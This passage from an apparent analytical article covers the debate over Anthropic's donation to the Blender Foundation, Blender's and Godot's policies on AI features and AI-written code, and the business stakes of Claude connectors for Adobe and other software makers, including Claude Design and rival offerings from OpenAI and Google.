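Some people worried about jobs. A commenter in *Anthropic AI funding Blender* wrote that AI can outdo people who are trying to build a portfolio, and asked who will be responsible for the damage to their job prospects. Siddi promised that the donation would support "human-driven development, art, and creativity". The money can pay programmers, but that doesn't help an illustrator who loses commissions to AI.

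Others objected to AI's environmental impact and to data centres pushing up the price of computer parts. One person on Blender's developer forum complained that memory now costs a month's income. The Foundation did not address these objections in its main replies.

However, refusing the donation would mainly have denied Anthropic a public association with a program that many artists trust. It wouldn't have saved any electricity or protected anyone's job. Removing the logo and ending the membership was a real concession to people who objected to that association, but it changed very little for those who thought Blender shouldn't accept the money at all.

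### Influence through money

The Foundation best answered the fear that Anthropic would gain control of Blender. A donor that provides 7% of the income can't dictate the roadmap, and because the code is open, others could develop their own version if the Foundation ever gave in to a company. Some people on the Godot forum were happy with the donation on those terms. One didn't mind it as long as the money paid for a programmer or documentation writer and nobody had to use LLMs.

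Influence can also be less direct, since an organization with low reserves may hesitate to annoy a company whose €240,000 it hopes to receive again next year. The risk grows with the number of large donors. Five patrons at 7% each would provide about a third of the funding, and they might want similar things. The Foundation's policy of balancing corporate and individual donations is meant to prevent this, but it sets no fixed limit for either.

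A single donation reduces this risk because there is no yearly payment to protect. It also ends the regular contact, which Siddi acknowledged some people could see as a form of relationship. Thacker said donors have no explicit influence but called implicit influence "more debatable".

### AI features inside Blender

The argument about the donation soon became mixed up with three other questions: whether Blender should have AI features, whether its developers should accept code written with AI, and whether outside programs such as Claude should be able to control Blender. A person could reasonably support some of these and oppose others.

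Siddi said that Blender has no generative AI and no plans to add any. Blender's *Guidelines for AI-enabled features* rule out making artwork or 3D shapes from a prompt, but allow AI that takes over repetitive work. One such feature, AI denoising, has been in Blender for years. It removes the grain from a rendered picture, so the artist gets a clean image sooner.

To qualify, a feature has to meet these requirements:

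- The AI model can run on the user's own computer, or anywhere else the user chooses.
- Its licence is compatible with copyleft, the principle that people who share modified versions of a program must pass on the same freedoms.
- Its developers trained it on lawfully licensed material.
- It helps with repetitive, non-creative work.

Claude doesn't meet the first requirement, because users can't install it themselves. Under these guidelines, Blender couldn't build Claude into the program, though it offers a server that lets Claude control the program from outside.

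The line between assisting and generating isn't always clear. Blender's list of possible features includes automatically placing the joints in a character's skeleton. One reader thought this sounded "quite generative" and would replace the work of riggers, the people who prepare characters for animation. The list also includes turning an image into a shader, which produces something new.

The licensing requirement is also open to dispute. Another reader had published work under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse it on certain conditions. This reader would consider AI training on that work a violation even if it were legal, and wanted the community to help decide what counts as properly licensed.

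One long-time user on the Godot forum was disappointed by the donation itself, which they felt went against the purpose of a free program for artists. They didn't want to jump to conclusions about future features, so their objection isn't resolved by a promise not to add generative AI, which addresses the fear that it would appear in Blender's menus.

### AI-written code in Blender's development

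Contributors send changes to Blender's code as pull requests, which other developers review before accepting. Blender's *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* responds to a growing number of pull requests that consist mostly of AI-written code. Contributors often don't disclose this, and they may not understand the code. When a reviewer asks a question, the contributor may pass it to the AI and send back the answer.

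Blender adapted the first version from the policy of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. The second version is stricter in some ways and looser in others:

| Subject | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Allowed if the contributor understands, reviews and tests it | Allowed on the same terms, but it has to meet a higher standard than other code |
| Disclosure | Required if a significant part comes from an AI tool | No general requirement; contributors mark AI text they copy word for word and explain their method for large or unfamiliar changes |
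| AI-generated images and 3D models | Not welcome | No separate rule |
| Authorship | The contributor is always the author | The same, and only humans can appear as authors or co-authors in the code's history |
| Tasks set aside for beginners | No separate rule | Contributors shouldn't solve them with AI |
| Copyright | The contributor vouches that the code complies with the licence | The same, with extra scrutiny for code that doesn't clearly build on existing code |

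In both versions, reviewers can close a pull request without reviewing it if they strongly suspect it breaks the policy. One participant thought this was more useful than a ban because it saves reviewers from arguing with people who ignore the rules.

The biggest loss for critics is the general disclosure requirement. One software engineer in the discussion wanted Blender to reject all AI-assisted code because it raises the same licensing, environmental and cultural problems as AI-generated pictures. If Blender did allow such code, the engineer considered disclosure "non-negotiable". Others replied that no one can tell a good programmer's AI-assisted code from handwritten code, so a ban would only encourage people to lie. That argument also weakens the case for a disclosure rule, but honest contributors would still follow one, and reviewers would then know what to check.

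One developer's experience shows why checking AI-written code matters. The developer had AI write a first version of a change that saves memory in Cycles, Blender's rendering engine. About 200 lines followed the pattern of existing code and were easy to accept. Another 20 converted numbers into a more compact format. The developer couldn't easily tell whether those lines were correct or where they had come from, so replaced them with code from a source that had a compatible licence.

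One artist, who posts work in communities that distrust or reject generative AI, was worried about reputation. The artist names Blender in the credits with a note that no generative AI was used. Another participant replied that the way programmers write Blender has no effect on how an artist makes a picture. That is true, but the artist wanted to avoid supporting AI companies at all, so it mattered whether Blender's developers use those companies' products.

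Godot's rules on AI are stricter than Blender's proposal, which relies much more on the contributor's judgement. Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) announced rules that forbid using AI to write substantial pieces of code and limit it to minor help such as code completion. Contributors must disclose even that help if they use it to write code.

### Outside programs that use the API

The Claude connector is separate from both of these debates. It doesn't put an AI model inside Blender, and using it doesn't add AI-written code to Blender's source. The second version of the contribution policy also excludes extensions, so it doesn't restrict people who write add-ons with AI.

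Blender maintains its API for individuals and companies, even when they use it for things that don't fit Blender's mission. It considers this part of the freedom that its licence, the GNU GPL, gives users.

This is a strong answer to anyone who wants Blender to block Claude. Rules against particular uses would restrict the freedom many people value in Blender and be hard to enforce against independent projects such as Ahuja's.

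Blender's argument about software freedom is a weaker defence of what it did in April. An open API lets others connect their tools to Blender, but Blender Lab developed the MCP server itself. The Foundation could also have kept the API open and turned down Anthropic's money. Thacker reports that Bart Veldhuizen, founder of the community news site BlenderNation, offered a contrasting view to Blender's argument.

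### What Blender had adopted by December

On 1 May, Siddi said Blender urgently needed to define its position on generative AI and promised public discussions based on drafts by the Blender team. On Blender's developer forum, the discussion of the contribution policy had 96 replies by 9 May. In July the policy was still labelled a proposal, and it's unclear whether Blender had formally adopted it by December 2026.

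The guidelines for AI features state Blender's position more firmly, but they don't include an adoption date or specify whether they are binding. Siddi also promised a stronger process for accepting donations, with progress reports in the Foundation's board meeting logs. The existing funding policy still applies, but it doesn't require the Foundation to consult contributors before accepting a large corporate donor.

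## What Anthropic and the software makers gain

Blender is free and depends on donations, but most of the software makers in the April release need paying customers. The connectors help them reach people who start a job by typing a request to Claude. In return, Anthropic can offer photo editing, CAD and a sample library without building them itself. The risk for the makers is that people who get finished work from Claude may stop caring whose tools it used.

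### How the connectors could make money

Anthropic sells subscriptions to Claude, and creative work can quickly use up a free account's allowance. A detailed Blender scene can take more than 100 tool calls, so anyone who regularly uses Claude for that kind of work will probably have to pay.

The connectors suit some software makers better than others. Splice charges a credit for each new sample, whether the producer finds it through Claude or on Splice's website. Autodesk requires a Fusion subscription, so Claude can't replace one. Adobe risks more because its connector gives away part of what people pay for. Someone who wants to straighten and crop a few headshots can now do it without a subscription or even an Adobe account.

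Adobe hopes to make up for this with new customers. David Wadhwani, president of its creativity and productivity business, told Axios that offering Adobe's tools in other companies' chatbots could attract them. Guests who run out of free functions can sign in, and they then have a reason to come back because their earlier work is in Adobe's cloud storage. Some will eventually want a function that needs a paid plan, or open their design in Express to refine it.

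Whether this pays off depends on whether new customers bring in more income than cancellations take away. If a lost Photoshop subscriber had brought in three times as much as a new customer on a cheaper plan, 1,000 cancellations would offset the income from 3,000 new customers. The analyst firm Futurum asks in its commentary *Adobe’s Creative Agent Expansion Raises the Bar for AI-Powered Creative Work* whether Adobe's presence on other companies' AI platforms will bring new users or weaken its own platform over time.

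Adobe's public figures don't settle this. In June, Adobe (2026) announced that its tools were available on platforms that reach "hundreds of millions of people worldwide", including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those people are the potential audience, and most of them may never have used an Adobe tool on those platforms. The announcement gives no figures for connector users or the revenue from them.

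### Why Adobe calls the connector "a taste"

The connector promotes a larger Adobe product, the Firefly AI Assistant, which works in much the same way and entered public beta a day before the connector came out. In its launch post for the connector, Adobe says Claude users get "a taste of what's possible" and directs anyone who wants more to the assistant.

| | Claude connector | Firefly AI Assistant |
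|---|---|---|
| Where people use it | In Claude, alongside connectors from other companies | In Adobe's Firefly web app |
| Generative functions | Very few | Text to image, Generative Fill, Replace Background and others |
| Earlier versions of a file | Claude has to return to an earlier link | The user can see how the file changed at each step |
| Working with colleagues | Users share the finished files | Users can invite people to comment inside the assistant |
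| Personal preferences | The user states them or puts them in a skill | The assistant learns them over time |

Adobe's obvious interest in keeping its best functions for its own assistant may not explain why Claude lacks them. Adobe lets its portrait skill make a few generative edits in OpenAI's Codex, which it would have no reason to do if it were only protecting Firefly.

The gap has grown since April. By June, Firefly AI Assistant could create a logo and colour palette from a description, turn product photos into a short video, and assemble clips into a first cut. Adobe had also added public betas of similar assistants to Photoshop, Premiere, Illustrator, InDesign and Frame.io. According to Adobe's *The age of creative agents* (2026), the company also wants to sell the underlying agent to marketing departments.

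Adobe supports this strategy with its own survey of more than 16,000 creators, 75% of whom said creative AI was integrated into or essential to how they work. The published results don't show whether these creators would rather use it in Adobe's programs or in a chatbot.

### Becoming a function in someone else's product

Software makers risk becoming easier to replace when customers use their products through Claude. In an example on Anthropic's website, a business owner asks Claude to find last year's weakest month for revenue, plan a promotion, create the artwork in Canva and prepare the campaign in HubSpot, a marketing program. If another company's connector could make equally good artwork, the owner would only have to replace Canva's name in the request.

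Users often won't name a program at all. Deepti Pradeep, Adobe's senior director of agentic AI, said the goal of the company's ChatGPT plugin is to let people name the result they want while the plugin picks the tools, according to techtiff's *ChatGPT Just Put Adobe to Work*. This is convenient, but people who never learn which program fixed their photo have less reason to pay for that program later.

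Adobe says many people will still want the full programs. In TechRadar's *'We like transparency, but we also like control'*, Zorana Gee, a senior product director at Adobe, said some users still want "knobs and controls" and that conversation was unlikely to replace them completely. "Words are hard, communication is hard," Gee explained.

The photo-editing tests support Gee on this point, since models that knew the right tools still usually misjudged how strongly to apply them. A photographer with a slider can stop at the right amount. The models' weakness protects Adobe's business with professionals more than its business with casual users, who may be happy with a picture that is roughly right. It will protect Adobe less as models improve.

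### Greenfield's case for letting outside AI into Photoshop

Ely Greenfield, Adobe's technology chief, expected conversational interfaces to become a "powerful force multiplier for creativity" a year before Adobe previewed local access (Greenfield, 2025, *Our view on Agentic AI*). In the essay's subtitle, he promised assistants "in your favorite apps", whereas the November 2026 plan lets people direct those apps from Claude or another company's AI.

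Greenfield's justification, in the interview with Guyot, was "vous restez notre client" ("you remain our customer"). This makes sense for the local access that Adobe plans for 2027, because Claude will work in the copy of Photoshop on the user's computer, so the user will still need Photoshop even if they rarely open its menus. The hosted connector is less powerful, but it requires no Adobe program, so in this respect it is a bigger threat to subscriptions.

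Several things about price and scope are still unclear:

- **The subscription.** Adobe presents local access as a feature for Creative Cloud professionals, but hasn't made clear whether every plan will include it or whether some will cost more.
- **Usage limits.** The edits will run on the user's computer, so they should cost Adobe little. Adobe could still limit how much an outside agent may do, or charge for functions that run on its servers.
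- **The programs.** Moltenbrey (2026), in *Adobe Max-es out Firefly, Creative Cloud, and GenStudio*, describes MCP support for all of Adobe's desktop creative tools, but then names only the four that Adobe previewed.
- **The agent's powers.** Guyot's article raises the question of how far outside agents will be able to go, and on what conditions.

A designer will probably also have to pay both Adobe for Photoshop and Anthropic for enough use of Claude. Adobe's own assistant could look cheaper, depending on its price.

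### Claude Design: a partner that also competes

Anthropic also has its own design product, Claude Design. The user describes a one-page document, a slide deck or an app screen, and Claude builds a first version. The user can then edit the text, drag and resize elements, comment on them, or adjust spacing and colour with sliders that Claude creates for that design. According to Anthropic's *Claude Design*, people can now use the product in any conversation with Claude.

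Companies can also load their design system, the standard components and styles that keep their products consistent. Claude builds with those components and checks the result against the system before showing it. Once a design is ready, Claude Code can turn it into working software.

More than one million people used Claude Design in its first week, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors* (Tarre, 2026). The figure measures strong initial interest, not how many people kept using the product. In June, Claude Design was in beta for subscribers on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, so many of the early users were probably already paying for Claude. Claude Design also shares usage limits with Claude's other products, so its revenue is hard to separate from theirs.

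Claude Design can export to PDF, PowerPoint and HTML, or send work to other companies' products. Tarre lists Adobe, Canva, Miro, Gamma, Wix, Vercel, Replit, Lovable and Base44. Claude Design can bring these companies customers. Miro says teams can move a concept from Claude to its online whiteboard early and develop it there together.

But the export only helps a partner if the user still has work to do in the partner's software. Suppose a café owner needs a flyer. Claude could fill in an Adobe Express template through the connector, or make the flyer in Claude Design and export it as a PDF. If the PDF is good enough, the owner can send it to the printer without opening Express or Canva. Anthropic also has an advantage over Adobe and Canva because it decides how prominently Claude's interface features Claude Design.

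Adobe competes with Anthropic too. In November it previewed Firefly Builder, which turns a written description into a prototype of a website, presentation or app, much as Claude Design does. Firefly Builder was still in private beta. Adobe also offers other companies' AI models in its programs and added a new OpenAI image model shortly before the Claude connector came out.

### What OpenAI and Google offer

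OpenAI got Adobe's tools first, but Anthropic was the first to offer them as one connector that works across several programs. Its lead was short:

| Date | AI product | What Adobe offers there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | ChatGPT | Photoshop, Express and Acrobat, which users call by name |
| 28 April 2026 | Claude | One connector with more than 50 tools, including some for Premiere and InDesign |
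| By July 2026 | ChatGPT Work and Codex | The same kind of connector |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT | One plugin with more than 70 tools, including Acrobat and Firefly |
| By November 2026 | Google Gemini | Access to Adobe's tools |

The August plugin replaced the separate one for Photoshop, according to Adobe (2026). It can edit photos, resize videos, create PDFs and search the user's Creative Cloud files. It has at least 20 more tools than the Claude connector had at launch, but Adobe has since added Acrobat to Claude as well, so the current difference may be smaller. In *You can now plug Adobe straight into ChatGPT*, May (2026) considered it debatable whether using Adobe's tools this way was a good idea.

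Adobe's tools came to Google's Gemini later. In June, Adobe had only announced plans for Gemini, but by 12 November Moltenbrey listed it among the places where the tools were available. Their functions there may differ from those in Claude or ChatGPT, because Adobe adapts its connectors to each platform.

Adobe benefits from this competition because it could send customers to ChatGPT or Gemini if Anthropic limited what the connector could do. Anthropic can't rely on Adobe's tools to attract people who could use those tools with the AI product they already have.

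### How easy it is to switch

MCP makes switching between AI models easier. Adobe's connectors for different AI platforms all use it, so a designer who moves from Claude to ChatGPT can install the Adobe plugin there, sign in and find the same Creative Cloud files.

It isn't always this simple. SketchUp still named Claude as its only supported AI model in August, and rabidgremlin needed an extra program to connect Codex to Affinity. Other things also have to move with the user:

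| What the user has in Claude | What happens after a switch |
|---|---|
| A paid plan | The user needs a new one for similar access elsewhere |
| Skills | The instructions can be copied, but some may refer to tools or rules that differ in the new application |
| Claude Design projects | The user can export a PDF, PowerPoint or HTML file, but loses Claude's editor and the sliders it made |
| SketchUp models from a chat | Only the versions the user has downloaded are safe to rely on |
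| Tool permissions | The user has to set them again |

Switching is harder for a company than for a freelancer. A company may have a yearly contract, a design system that an administrator has approved in Claude Design, and staff who know which requests work. It can keep the original design files, but someone has to set up and test everything again.

People who use Photoshop or Fusion every day would probably find it harder to give up those programs than to give up Claude. A studio with ten years of layered Photoshop files can try a different AI model in an afternoon, but to leave Adobe it would have to check that another program opens those files correctly and teach its staff to use it. Adobe's own assistant could make leaving harder, because the preferences it learns, and the characters and objects users save in Firefly, stay useful only while those users keep working in Adobe's software.
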